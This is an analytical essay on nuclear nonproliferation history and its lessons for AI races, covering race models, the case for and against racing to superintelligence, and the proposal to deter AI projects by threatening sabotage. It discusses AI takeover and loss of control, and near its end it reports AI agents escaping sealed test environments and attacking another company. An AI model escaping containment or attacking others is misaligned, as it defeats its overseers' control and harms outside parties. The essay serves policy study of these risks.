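The United States has often imposed sanctions on countries with nuclear weapons programmes, and the programmes have usually continued. Miller argues in *The Secret Success of Nonproliferation Sanctions* (2014) that this record leaves out the cases where the threat of sanctions worked. Suppose ten governments consider building a bomb and eight decide against it because they fear sanctions. The two with the least to lose go ahead, and sanctions fail to stop them. A count of the sanctions imposed would include these two failures but miss the eight successes.

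Miller tested this argument on data from 1950 to 2000 and on the cases of South Korea and Taiwan. He found that countries that depended on the United States stopped starting weapons programmes after the late 1970s, when Congress made the threat of sanctions credible. Nearly a dozen new programmes began between 1960 and 1980, and only a couple have begun since, according to Brown University (*Nicholas Miller*). The Glenn Amendment, one of the main laws, cuts off a wide range of assistance and trade to a country that newly acquires the bomb. A president cannot decline to apply it, according to the Carnegie Endowment (2023). In practice the threat has been less firm. The United States imposed sanctions on India and Pakistan after their tests in 1998, but lifted most of them in 2001, when it wanted support after the September 11 attacks.

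Julia Macdonald points out in the roundtable that the suppliers' group also began work in the mid-1970s, which makes it hard to separate the effect of sanctions from that of export controls. Coe accepts that sanctions worked but thinks Miller neglected the Soviet Union's role. Sanctions work only if a government expects relief when it gives way, so Miller (2019) recommends making relief prompt and meaningful. The American withdrawal in 2018 from the 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran showed other governments that they could give way and still lose that relief.

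Other researchers doubt how much these statistics can show. *Examining Explanations for Nuclear Proliferation* (2015) tested 31 supposed causes of proliferation and found that few explained it well and even fewer helped predict it. Kaplow's *The Changing Face of Nuclear Proliferation* (2024) objects that earlier studies assumed the causes had stayed the same since 1945. The Nonproliferation Treaty's effect is especially hard to assess because governments that do not want a bomb are also the most willing to sign it. CSIS's *Statistically Identifying the NPT’s Effect on Nuclear Proliferation* asks whether statistics can isolate that effect at all.

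The case histories are more convincing than the exact percentages. In South Korea and Taiwan, American officials found a weapons programme and threatened to withdraw support the government could not do without, and the work stopped. Such threats were much less effective against North Korea, which hardly traded with the United States and relied on China for protection.

### How much a design is worth

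In 1964 the weapons laboratory in Livermore, California, began the Nth Country Experiment. It hired two physicists who had just finished their doctorates and knew nothing about weapons design, and asked them to design a bomb from public sources. A third physicist later replaced one of them. They rejected the gun design of the Hiroshima bomb as too easy and chose implosion. When they needed a test, they described it in writing, and the laboratory's experts told them what the result would have been. In less than three years they had a design that the laboratory thought would work.

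The experiment showed that a country with a few good physicists could design a bomb without stealing plans. But the physicists did not have to make or cast plutonium or build anything, and they got reliable test results without running a test site. They also had the advantage of knowing that implosion worked.

The hydrogen bomb was harder to work out, but Howard Morland, a journalist with little scientific training, figured out much of the design. In March 1979, a judge stopped *The Progressive* from printing his article about it. During the case, researchers found government reports on hydrogen bombs on the open shelves of the Los Alamos library, where officials had put them by mistake. Charles Hansen, a computer programmer who collected material on weapons, then described the design in a letter that a newspaper in Madison, Wisconsin, printed in September. The government dropped the case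 the next day.

The government's lawsuit confirmed to every reader that Morland was largely right. His article described a principle without the dimensions and calculations a designer would need, and a country would still have needed a working fission bomb to use it. The ban therefore protected little, and the publicity revealed more than the magazine could have alone.

### Centrifuges and the skill to run them

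A. Q. Khan, a Pakistani metallurgist, stole designs for gas centrifuges, which were more useful than a bomb design. In the early 1970s he worked for a Dutch subcontractor of Urenco, a European company that uses these centrifuges to enrich uranium. The centrifuges are cylinders that spin uranium gas so fast that the heavier uranium-238 moves towards the wall. A centrifuge plant can be much smaller than the wartime American enrichment plants and uses far less electricity, so it is easier to hide. Khan got access to the secret designs when his employer asked him to translate German documents. He returned to Pakistan in December 1975 with designs and a list of Urenco's suppliers.

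Pakistan bought many of its centrifuge parts openly, because export rules often covered complete centrifuges but not their components. According to Kroenig, experienced Chinese technicians stayed at the enrichment plant in the early 1980s until it was fully running, and China also supplied a bomb design and highly enriched uranium. He dates Pakistan's first assembled weapon to 1990.

Between 1987 and 2002 Khan and his associates passed centrifuge technology to Iran, Libya and North Korea. How much of this Pakistan's government approved is still in dispute. Libya also received a bomb design. When it gave up its programme in 2003, however, it had enriched almost no uranium, and many of its centrifuge parts were still in boxes. Iran had more engineers and made more progress, but it did not enrich uranium in a working chain of centrifuges until 2006, nearly twenty years after its first purchase.

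The sociologists Donald MacKenzie and Graham Spinardi interviewed American weapons designers for *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons* (1995). They argued that documents are not enough to build a nuclear weapon, because designers learn much of their judgement by working with experienced colleagues and seeing test results. If a generation stopped designing and testing, some of that skill would disappear, and a later generation would have to recreate it. They pointed out that later weapons programmes often took longer than the Manhattan Project, even with help from spies or allies.

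Those delays are weaker evidence than they seem, because much of the time went on reactors and ore. A later American mistake supports MacKenzie and Spinardi's argument better. Around 2000 the United States needed more of a secret warhead material known as Fogbank, which it had stopped making about a decade earlier. Most of the people who had made it were gone, and the records were incomplete. Restarting production took years, and the new batches failed until engineers discovered that the old process had left in an impurity the material needed.

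Scott Kemp, a physicist, disagrees with those who think a lack of skill or parts will stop most countries from building nuclear weapons. In *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes* (2014), he studied countries that built centrifuges themselves. According to Miller's summary, Kemp concluded that a country with fairly modest technical skills could make enough highly enriched uranium for a bomb without a reactor or any easily detected sign. Most countries that developed centrifuges on their own did so undetected. In an early example that supports Kemp, Gernot Zippe, an Austrian engineer who had worked on centrifuges as a prisoner in the Soviet Union, rebuilt the machine at the University of Virginia with a very small team between 1958 and 1960.

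Zippe had brought the skill with him, though. Iraq had engineers and billions of dollars. Kroenig describes how it tried centrifuges, lasers and two chemical methods between 1981 and 1991 before settling on electromagnetic separation, which the Americans had used during the Second World War. Export controls and secrecy probably delay a poorly organised programme for years, but Kemp is right that they cannot stop a capable country determined to build a bomb. Japan and Germany have had centrifuge plants for decades and have no bomb because their governments decided against one.

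### Waltz and Sagan

In *The Spread of Nuclear Weapons* (1981), subtitled "More May Be Better", the American political scientist Kenneth Waltz disputed the view, held by most governments, that every new nuclear state is a danger. He argued that wars often start because leaders expect to win easily, and that nuclear weapons make that mistake hard to commit. Even a weak country could deter a strong one, because an attacker would have to be sure of destroying every bomb. He thought new nuclear states would be cautious, like the old ones, because their leaders also want to survive. He favoured a slow spread, which would give each region time to adjust.

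India and Pakistan are his best evidence from outside the Cold War. They fought three wars between 1947 and 1971, before either had a usable arsenal. In 1999, a year after both had tested bombs, Pakistani troops crossed the dividing line in Kashmir near Kargil. India drove them back but kept its forces on its side of the line, although crossing would have made the fighting easier.

Scott Sagan, who debated Waltz in a joint book in 1995, replied that military organisations control nuclear weapons, rather than governments acting as single rational minds. These organisations follow routines, protect their own interests and sometimes hide their mistakes. Officers are also more likely than civilians to think war is inevitable and so to favour attacking early. In this view, Kargil is a warning because Pakistan's army, with little scrutiny from the civilian government, planned an operation that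 relied on the bomb to limit India's response.

Sagan's strongest evidence comes from American records of the Cuban missile crisis, which he examined in *The Limits of Safety* (1993). On the night of 25 October 1962, a guard at a base in Duluth, Minnesota, shot at a figure climbing the fence, probably a bear, and set off a sabotage alarm. At an airfield in Wisconsin, faulty wiring rang the wrong bell, and pilots who believed war had begun ran to fighters armed with nuclear weapons. An officer stopped them by driving onto the runway and flashing his lights. This happened during the United States' most dangerous crisis, even though the country had more money and experience than any new nuclear state would have.

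Waltz answered that none of these accidents had led to a nuclear war, and that fear of one makes leaders correct mistakes. Both arguments can fit the same event. In March 2022 India accidentally fired a cruise missile into Pakistan, the sort of failure Sagan expected. The missile carried no warhead and killed nobody. Pakistan did not fire back, which is what Waltz would have predicted.

Waltz's argument also assumes that a country can survive the years before its arsenal is secure. A preface to Fuhrmann's *Preventive War and the Spread of Nuclear Programs* cites attacks on nuclear programmes as evidence against Waltz's view that proliferation brings stability. It adds that many of the programmes attacked were peaceful and under IAEA inspection. The strikes on Iran in 2025 and 2026 are further examples of attacks on nuclear programmes.

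The fact that no nuclear war has happened since the first Soviet test in 1949 does not show that the risk is negligible. If the chance of one had been 1 per cent every year, there would still have been a 46 per cent chance of avoiding one for the following 77 years. More nuclear states would also mean more pairs that could fight. Nine countries make 36 pairs, while the 25 that Kennedy feared would have made 300. Most of those pairs would have no quarrel, but both states in each hostile pair would need secure weapons, reliable warnings and time to learn how the other behaves in a crisis.

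## The case for and against racing to superintelligence, 2013–2026

In the nuclear races, each government mainly feared that its rival would finish first. People who study a race to superintelligence also fear that the winner will lose control of what it has built. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), a technical report from Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, combines both dangers in one simple model.

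### How a race wears down safety

In the model, several teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability, c, and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is c − s, and the highest score wins. The winning team's AI works as intended with probability s, that team's level of safety, and otherwise causes a disaster.

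A team's payoff is 1 if its own AI works, 0 if anyone's AI causes a disaster, and 1 − e if a rival's AI works, where e stands for enmity. At e = 0 the team does not care who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

Suppose two teams know each other's capabilities, and one is ahead by 0.2. The trailing team can win only by choosing a safety level more than 0.2 below the leader's. Under full enmity, it gains nothing if the leader wins, so it would accept almost any risk to overtake. The leader can prevent this only by lowering its safety level to 0.2, which leaves an 80 per cent chance of disaster.

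If enmity is 0.5, the leader can afford a safety level of 0.4. To overtake, the trailing team would have to go just below 0.2, which would be worth just under 0.2 to it. If it lets the leader win, it can expect 0.4 × (1 − 0.5), or 0.2, so it gains nothing by cutting corners. The chance of disaster falls to 60 per cent. In general,

leader's safety = lead / enmity

up to a maximum of 1. Doubling the lead helps as much as halving the enmity.

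Armstrong and colleagues also varied the number of teams and how much they know. If each team's capability is a random number between 0 and 2, their formulas give these chances of disaster:

| | Teams know nobody's capability | Each knows only its own | Everyone knows everyone's |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two teams, enmity 0.5 | 0% | 19% | 23% |
| Two teams, enmity 1 | 0% | 33% | 42% |
| Five teams, enmity 0.5 | 20% | 44% | 45% |
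| Five teams, enmity 1 | 60% | 67% | 67% |

More competitors and more hostility make these races more dangerous. More surprisingly, the races are safer when teams know less about where they stand. A leader that can see a rival close behind knows it has to cut corners on safety, while a team that doesn't know how close the race is has less reason to think a small cut in safety will decide it.

The Manhattan Project does not fit that last result well, since its scientists feared the German programme more because they knew so little about it. The teams in the model do not know their rivals' strength either, but they know the odds and do not assume the worst, while real governments often do. Armstrong and colleagues also warn that secrecy can make it harder to build trust. Their model leaves out both trust-building and negotiation between the teams.

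### Later models and an experiment

Stafford and colleagues (2022) combined the security dilemma of nuclear arms races with the economics of patent races. According to Hatz, they found that closely matched rivals are especially dangerous, and that investing in safety can increase the total risk because it encourages states to deploy less mature systems sooner. For example, suppose rapid development carries a 20 per cent risk of disaster, slow development carries a 5 per cent risk, and a government will accept up to 12 per cent. The government develops slowly. If a new safety technique then halves both risks, the government will accept the 10 per cent risk of rapid development and speed up, which doubles its risk from 5 to 10 per cent.

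Emery-Xu and colleagues have studied how uncertainty affects such races. In the 2013 model, the team with the higher score always wins, so when two teams are almost level, a tiny cut in precautions decides the winner. If luck plays a part, the same cut improves a team's odds only a little, so it is less tempting. But a team with a comfortable lead can no longer be sure of winning, so it has more reason to hurry.

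*Racing to Ruin* (2026) models firms whose progress exposes all of them to the same disaster. When the risk is high compared with the profits, the firms are in an assurance game, in which each wants to stop if and only if its rivals stop. But if they cannot observe one another well, the race becomes a war of attrition, in which each keeps going in the hope that the others will give up first. Ignorance makes this race more dangerous because each firm needs to know whether its rivals have stopped, not how capable they are. Policymakers should therefore be careful with the 2013 result, because although knowing that a rival is close may make a state reckless, the state cannot safely stop without knowing whether the rival has stopped too.

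*Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports an experiment in which people playing a simplified AI race chose between safe and unsafe development. Players who had fallen behind chose the unsafe option more often. Players also responded to their opponent's earlier choices, and their attitude to risk alone did not explain what they chose. They had far less at stake than a government does, but Khrushchev took one of the greatest risks of the Cold War, putting missiles in Cuba, when the Soviet Union was well behind the United States in long-range missiles.

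Researchers cannot use any of these models to estimate how likely a disaster is, because they have to supply that probability themselves. Roussel and colleagues, for example, give each state a choice between a complete pause and a race with a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. A reader who puts the risk at 1 per cent or 50 per cent will get a different answer from the same equations.

### The argument for racing

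Most advocates of a race write about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that is at least as good as the most competent humans at every kind of mental work. They expect superintelligence to follow soon after. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) oppose a race but first set out the case for one. That case has four premises: AGI is possible soon; controlling it before anyone else gives a state a decisive strategic advantage, enough to dominate every other state; a country's security therefore depends on who gets there first; and some other state is racing or soon will be.

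Advocates of racing also argue that AGI could cure diseases and speed up economic growth, and that delay would postpone these benefits. Safety researchers may need more capable models to study and to use as assistants, in which case slowing AI down would slow safety research too. And if AI systems begin to improve AI research itself, a small lead could quickly grow into a very large one.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the case for racing at length in *Situational Awareness* (2024), writing that "the free world's very survival will be at stake". He took the danger of losing control of AI seriously and thought a lead was the best protection against it. He argued that a country could slow down at the most dangerous moment and use part of its lead to work on safety only if it was one or two years ahead, rather than one or two months. Once it was clear that the United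 States would win, he thought, the US could offer China a share of the peaceful benefits and promise not to interfere in its affairs, in return for rules against the spread of dangerous AI.

The 2013 model supports the first part of this. With full enmity, increasing the lead from 0.2 to 0.6 cuts the chance of disaster from 80 to 40 per cent. The nuclear record supports the second part less well. Bohr and Stimson both warned that an offer from a country about to win, or already holding the weapon, would look like coercion. Boudreaux and colleagues, whose 2025 study Hatz reviews, conclude that the Soviet Union saw the Baruch Plan as an attempt to make American dominance permanent, and that rivals will not see a similar AI proposal as fair.

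In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the top recommendation in its annual report, according to AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America’s National Security*. The heads of AI companies had made related arguments. Dario Amodei of Anthropic wrote that year that a coalition of democracies should use AI to achieve "robust military superiority", and Sam Altman of OpenAI also wanted democracies to get there before authoritarian states. Companies have a commercial interest in this argument. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note, for example, that OpenAI has cited competition with China as a reason not to restrict its use of copyrighted material.

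The Trump administration has described AI development as a race. In February 2025 Chris Wright, the energy secretary, called it "Manhattan Project 2" (Gibbons 2026, *The Manhattan Project Mindset*). The government's AI Action Plan, published that July, had "Winning the Race" in its title and called it imperative that the United States and its allies win. The administration has also compared its Genesis Mission to the Manhattan Project, according to China-US Focus, and describes it as the largest consolidation of federal scientific resources since the Apollo programme.

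But the Genesis Mission is a programme for using AI in scientific research, and a government can want to lead in AI without making superintelligence its goal. Katzke and Futerman observed in December 2024 that most American policymakers still wanted a general technological advantage over China.

Some advocates of racing also oppose safety rules because they think any delay makes a country vulnerable. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* (2025) disputes this view and traces it partly to the political scientist A. F. K. Organski. He held that a clearly dominant state prevents war because weaker states dare not attack it and it can get what it wants without fighting. Groves made a similar promise in 1945, and the United States did keep its lead for most of the next twenty years. But the country became steadily easier to destroy during that time, because the Soviet Union could build enough bombs without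 being ahead.

### The Manhattan Trap

Katzke and Futerman accept the main premises of the case for racing but argue that they lead to the opposite conclusion. They assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that states are rational and understand this.

On those premises, a rival has reason to treat an American project as a threat to its existence. A decisive advantage would have to include a way to overcome nuclear deterrence, so China or Russia might risk a limited attack on data centres before the project was finished. Katzke and Futerman see three ways to avoid this danger. The rival might not understand what superintelligence means, but then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no need to race either. The project might stay secret, but that is unlikely because it needs enormous data centres. Or the rival might expect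 to win, in which case the race is close and neither side has time to spare for safety. Spying could also erase the American lead, but preventing it would give the rival more reason to attack.

The next danger is loss of control. An AI that could defeat a great power's armed forces could also defeat its owner. Katzke and Futerman add that a lead becomes decisive only if the AI improves extremely fast, since rivals could otherwise catch up or intervene. Methods of control are most likely to fail during such rapid improvement.

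They also argue that a controlled superintelligence would endanger democracy in the country that built it. The company, official or agency in charge would have the same overwhelming advantage over other Americans as the United States would have over other countries. A race would make this worse, because the government would have to build the system quickly and in secret.

The argument about control is the most convincing of the three, because it follows almost directly from what advocates of racing believe. The argument about war is less certain. Katzke and Futerman cite a war game in which states that were falling behind regularly turned to military conflict, but the players did not risk the destruction of real cities. In the early 1960s, the American government decided against striking China's nuclear programme, although several officials wanted to. The argument about democracy gives reason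 to think that an American victory might be much worse than its supporters expect, but not that it would be as bad for Americans as a Chinese one.

One of their examples shows how a sensible government could still choose to build superintelligence. Suppose American leaders see a 10 per cent chance of losing control if they build it and a 20 per cent chance that China will build it if they do not, an outcome they consider equally bad. Building is then the better choice. But if building also carries a 15 per cent chance of a ruinous war, the chance of avoiding both disasters is 0.90 × 0.85, or 76.5 per cent. The risk of building rises to 23.5 per cent, and waiting becomes safer. An agreement that cut the chance of a Chinese project to 5 per cent would favour waiting even without the risk of war.

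Katzke and Futerman conclude from arguments like these that the two countries are in a trust dilemma, or assurance game, and that an agreement could work even if the checks on it were far from perfect. This is too optimistic. In their table of payoffs, a state that restrains itself alone does only slightly worse than it would if both raced, but their own premises imply that it would be at its rival's mercy.

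How much a state must trust its rival before restraining itself depends on how dangerous it would be to win the race. Suppose mutual restraint is worth 10 to a state, mutual racing is worth −90, and restraint while the rival races is worth −100. If a state that races alone wins safely and gets 2, it should restrain itself only if it is at least 56 per cent sure that its rival will do the same. If racing alone would probably end in war or loss of control and is worth −50, it needs to be only about 14 per cent sure. Much of the disagreement about racing is about whether victory would be safe, though it often seems to be about China's intentions.

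Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion with a different argument. They list five ways a race could lead to catastrophe: an AI that takes power, a person or group that uses a controllable AI to dominate the world, a preventive war, a series of disruptions that ends in social collapse, and a slow transfer of decisions to machines until people no longer have a say. These dangers rest on different assumptions, so someone who dismisses one still has to consider the rest. If each had a 3 per cent chance and they were independent, the chance of at least one would be 14 per cent. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also doubt that the winner of a race could dominate everyone else. That weakens the case for racing, but it also weakens the argument for two of the dangers Katzke and Futerman describe, since a rival would have less reason to start a war over a smaller advantage.

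### If the rival races anyway

Advocates of racing reply that American restraint achieves nothing if China carries on. Acheson and the Joint Chiefs made the same argument about the hydrogen bomb, and Sakharov later agreed with them about Stalin. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum accept that racing may be justified against an opponent that is certain to race, but they think such certainty is implausible and that a country's own behaviour affects whether its opponent races. The Soviet order for a hydrogen bomb lends some support to this last point, since it came less than a month after Truman announced that the United States was going ahead.

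York's case for delaying the hydrogen bomb did not depend on Soviet restraint, however, because American fission bombs could still have deterred an attack. The equivalent question for AI is whether nuclear weapons would still deter a country that had superintelligence. If they would, a state could let a rival get ahead for a year or two without losing its independence. Advocates of racing assume they would not, which would leave a state that fell behind without that protection. But nobody has shown how an AI would find every submarine or stop every missile, and the advocates could be wrong about how soon one would.

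The other reply is that a lead leaves time for safety work. Hatz reports that Ord rejects plans to put off this work until just before powerful AI arrives. Soviet spies got into even Los Alamos, so Ord argues that even with security that good, rivals would be close behind and little time would remain. This is a good reason to begin safety work early, but a weaker objection to having a lead, since the Soviet Union still needed four years after Hiroshima to test a bomb.

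A bigger problem is that this lead belongs to a country, but the race is between companies. In the 2013 model, safety depends on the distance to the nearest competitor, whatever its nationality. If an American company is two years ahead of China but two months ahead of another American company, it has only two months to use for safety. To use a national lead for safety, the government would have to restrain all the country's companies together or merge their projects.

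Reducing the number of competing teams is a better reason for a Manhattan-style project than beating China. Armstrong and colleagues recommend encouraging teams to merge. In the table above, going from five hostile teams to two cuts the chance of disaster from 67 to 42 per cent when everyone's capabilities are known. But merging would also create the single, powerful and conspicuous project that Katzke and Futerman warn about, which could increase China's hostility enough to cancel the benefit.

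### Is China racing?

The case for racing to superintelligence depends on a rival that is also racing, and the evidence that the Chinese government is doing so is thin. China's 2017 national AI plan aimed for world leadership by 2030 in AI as a whole, not in superintelligence specifically. The State Council's "AI Plus" plan of August 2025 set adoption targets for AI agents and AI-equipped devices of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. A government that believed the first superintelligence would decide the world's future would probably not measure its progress by adoption.

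Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* reports evidence that the American story of a race rests on misconceptions about China's priorities. Samm Sacks, a researcher at the think tank New America, told the outlet it was "an open secret" in Washington that attaching the word China to a proposal gets it done. Some people who tell this story believe it, and others want contracts, investment or lighter regulation. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum also wrote in 2025 that they did not think the world was then in a race to AGI.

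Chinese companies are more ambitious than their government. The founder of DeepSeek has said that its goal is AGI, and in September 2025 the chief executive of Alibaba called superintelligence the ultimate aim. In the United States, too, companies set this goal before the government did. The National Interest's *China Is Winning the AI Race With America’s Own Manhattan Project Lessons* (2025) argues that China has learned from the wartime project's success, which it attributes to talent and steady research funding. If so, China could compete very effectively without a crash programme. But it would be competing in science generally, and an American crash programme would be a strange response.

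Public evidence is an incomplete guide to whether China's government wants to race. American export controls have restricted China's supply of advanced chips, so its government might want to race but be unable to do so at full speed. Official plans are also written for the public and may omit secret projects, just as Stalin did not publish his order of August 1945. However, Katzke and Futerman are probably right that a project on the scale of today's largest would be hard to hide, because satellites can photograph data centres under construction.

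American analysts underestimated the Soviet bomb programme in 1949 and overestimated Soviet missiles ten years later. An article in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2022) focuses on overestimation and warns AI researchers against rushing to win a race that does not exist.

The most reasonable reading is that China wants to be a leading AI power, that some of its companies want superintelligence, and that its government has not yet made racing to it a national priority. That could change quickly, and an openly declared American race would be one of the most likely causes.

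### Does the nuclear comparison hold?

Both sides borrow from nuclear history, and critics think neither should. Their most common objection is that AI is a general-purpose technology, more like electricity than a bomb. Hatz counts Klyman and Piliero, who discussed the comparison in the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists (2024), among those who make this objection. Horowitz and Kahn also make it in AI Frontiers' *Nuclear Non-Proliferation Is the Wrong Framework for AI Governance*. Hatz finds that, for this reason, scholars generally avoid calling the whole competition an arms race, although most accept that one could develop in military uses of AI.

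If the critics are right, their objections weaken the idea of a race more than the idea of restraint. The Center for a New American Security, or CNAS (2025), argues that developing AI has no clear endpoint, unlike building a bomb or landing on the moon. The winner may be the country that uses AI best in its factories, schools and armed forces, even if another country builds the most advanced model first. A commentary from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, similarly objects that the word "race" implies a finish line and a loser.

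Katzke and Futerman agree that an arms control treaty for AI in general would probably fail, because AI's military and civilian uses are too widespread and too hard to tell apart. But they argue that superintelligence is different, because it does not exist yet, so no economy depends on it, and a project to build it would need the largest data centres. However, companies now train their most advanced commercial models in those same data centres, and the same model may write software for a bank and help to design its own successor. An inspector would have to judge what the developer intended, which is the problem the Acheson–Lilienthal Report had tried to avoid. Katzke and Futerman also concede that control would become harder if developers learned to train a superintelligence with fewer chips or across many sites.

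Private companies also do most of the work on AI, whereas governments built and still control nuclear weapons. Gibbons, writing in War on the Rocks, compares the position of company heads to the American president's sole authority to order a nuclear launch. A president answers to voters and can be impeached, while a chief executive answers to investors. Armed forces try to keep every warhead safe, secure and under control, but an AI company makes money by giving as many people as possible access to its models. In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing escaped from a supposedly sealed environment and attacked another company, Hugging Face. Gibbons concludes that nuclear weapons are probably much easier to control than advanced AI.

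Her comparison also shows how much the Manhattan Project label leaves out. Groves was making one product for one customer, to win a war. CSIS's *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, which supports a modern version, acknowledges that today's competition relies on mathematics and model designs that are already widely known. Developers get ahead by refining them and by getting chips. A government could take over the companies' data centres, but it could not make the knowledge secret again.

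Minval Politika's Russian translation of a *Foreign Affairs* article (2026) argues that people who want a nuclear-style system for AI overestimate how well the original worked. Pressure from the superpowers and the cost of a bomb often held states back more than treaties did. Sweden and Switzerland gave up on the bomb partly because of the expense, and Argentina and Brazil did so after they became democracies. Determined states such as Pakistan and North Korea built it anyway, and luck helped to prevent a nuclear war. Like Zaidi and Dafoe, the article notes that AI has had no equivalent of Hiroshima. Models from several companies have escaped their test environments, but they haven't caused harm on a scale that would keep the public demanding controls. In the podcast *The Limits of the AI Nuclear Analogy*, LaRoche and Panda (2026) argue that governing AI at home is harder and more urgent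 than designing international systems.

Hatz answers that comparing two things can be useful because they differ. The 43 works in her review seldom propose copying a nuclear institution unchanged. Some use nuclear history for its concepts, such as deterrence and stability, which help writers identify exactly where AI doesn't fit them. Some use it as a warning. For example, the many criticisms of an "IAEA for AI" have led researchers to consider controlling chips, because inspectors can count chips more easily than they can examine software. Others use it to show that governments once took very ambitious plans seriously.

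Her defence is sound within its limits, but she selected only studies that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI, so she was bound to find people who think it offers some. She did not test whether they would have learned more from the history of electricity, aviation or biological weapons. People have used the Manhattan Project alone to argue for a crash programme, for steady research funding and for checking whether the other side is racing at all. A comparison that can support such different policies cannot settle an argument. It is most useful when it leads somebody to name the fact on which a nuclear policy depended, so that others can look for the same fact in AI.

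Other countries can detect a nuclear test, as the United States did with the first Soviet one in 1949. York's plan to wait and Bundy's idea of a test ban both relied on that kind of signal, but no single event would mark the arrival of superintelligence. A company could use a system to greatly speed up its own research for months before outsiders understood what the system could do, and experts might still disagree after seeing it. A state that held back until its rival had clearly moved might therefore find out too late, and one that raced would have no clear way to tell when it had won and could stop.

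## Deterring an AI project by threatening to sabotage it

A state that fears a rival's AI project could try to stop it instead of racing against it. In March 2025, Center for AI Safety director Dan Hendrycks, former Google head Eric Schmidt, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI, proposed that states deter such projects by threatening to sabotage them. They called this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after the mutual assured destruction of the Cold War. Their paper, *Superintelligence Strategy*, combined MAIM with limits on the spread of advanced chips and efforts to stay competitive in AI.

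### Why a rival would not wait

Like Katzke and Futerman, the three men expect a rival to see the project as a threat to its survival, whether the project's owner keeps control of the superintelligence or loses it. Promises would not help much. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) point out that an American promise to use superintelligence only for peaceful purposes would not reassure Russia.

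They see the most danger in what they call an intelligence recursion, in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. They consider this so dangerous because it might turn a lead of months into one that nobody could close.

A worried state would begin by spying to find out how far its rival had got. It could then secretly interfere with the training of a model, move on to open cyberattacks, and as a last resort bomb the data centres. Hendrycks and Khoja think AI projects are now vulnerable to all of this. The data centres are too large and give off too much heat to build underground easily, most companies have lax security, and the best chips come through fragile supply chains. Protecting a project would take time and money that its developer needs for the race.

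The proposal includes measures to keep such threats from starting a war. Governments would discuss which activities they would not tolerate and make clear how their responses would escalate, so that a rival would not mistake minor sabotage for the start of an invasion. They would build data centres far from cities, avoid fortifying them heavily, and eventually let others verify what they were doing there.

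### Prevention instead of retaliation

A nuclear-armed state threatens to retaliate after an attack, which would be obvious. Under MAIM, a state acts before its rival has the capability it fears, based on evidence about work inside the rival's laboratories. Hendrycks and Khoja accept this difference and describe MAIM as preemption. They reject the objection, from Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney's *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, that MAIM lacks the reliable retaliation of nuclear deterrence. They also think MAIM would work even if the victim could not identify the attacker, because a developer who expects sabotage has reason to hold back regardless of who would carry it out.

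Preemption usually means striking an enemy who is about to attack. Sabotaging an unfinished AI project is closer to a preventive attack, like Israel's bombing of Osirak. Hendrycks and Khoja use a similar example, the American effort to stop Iran's nuclear programme. Five months after they wrote, the United States was at war with Iran again. Iran also had no nuclear weapons to retaliate with, whereas China and the United States both have them.

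Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, objects that MAIM reverses the logic of the Cold War because it depends on AI projects being vulnerable to attack, while nuclear peace depended on weapons that could survive a first strike.

### When an attack would pay

Four quantities determine whether a state gains by attacking a rival's project. Let p be the chance that the project succeeds if nobody interferes, L the loss the state would then suffer, s the chance that sabotage works, and C the expected cost of retaliation and war. The state gains by attacking if

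p × L × s > C

Suppose that L is 1,000 units of harm and that the state has three options. All the figures in the table are invented.

| Option | Chance it works (s) | Expected cost (C) | Better than doing nothing if p exceeds | Best of the three if p is |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Covert sabotage | 30% | 5 | 1.7% | 1.7–22.5% |
| Open cyberattack | 50% | 50 | 10% | 22.5–75% |
| Missile strike | 70% | 200 | 29% | Above 75% |

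A state that does this calculation naturally escalates step by step as the rival's project comes closer to success. It does not fire missiles as soon as doing so would be better than doing nothing, because less drastic methods still offer a better tradeoff.

If the developer protects its computers so well that neither covert sabotage nor a cyberattack has any real chance of working, missiles become the best option once p passes 29 per cent instead of 75 per cent. Good computer security could therefore make a bombing more likely. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum prefer mutual deterrence to a race because it slows both sides down. But they warn that if projects became very resistant to other kinds of sabotage, deterrence would depend entirely on the threat of missiles and become dangerously unstable.

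The state does not know p, so it may attack a harmless project or miss a dangerous one. Suppose that one large project in ten is a real bid for superintelligence that would succeed unless stopped by missiles, and that the state's spies raise the alarm over 80 per cent of real bids and 20 per cent of harmless projects. Out of 100 projects, they raise 8 justified alarms and 18 false ones, and miss 2 real bids. After an alarm, the chance that the project is dangerous is 8 in 26, or 31 per cent, which is just enough to justify an attack. The state therefore attacks after every alarm, bombing 18 harmless projects to stop at most 8 dangerous ones.

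Waiting for better evidence can leave the state worse off. Suppose it waits until it is 90 per cent sure, but the developer has meanwhile copied the model to other sites, which has cut the chance of stopping it from 70 to 20 per cent. An attack would then prevent an expected loss of 0.9 × 1,000 × 0.2, or 180, which is less than the 200 the state would lose by attacking. The state would have gained by attacking earlier, when it was unsure.

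### What a rival can see

In *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025), Jason Ross Arnold argues in detail that states could not watch one another well enough for such deterrence to work. Spies can count chips and data centres, but these may be poor measures of progress. The Chinese company DeepSeek surprised American officials in January 2025 with a model that needed far less computing infrastructure than its American rivals. Arnold imagines American analysts seeing China stockpile chips for a national cloud service and mistaking this for a race to superintelligence, or missing an important new model design.

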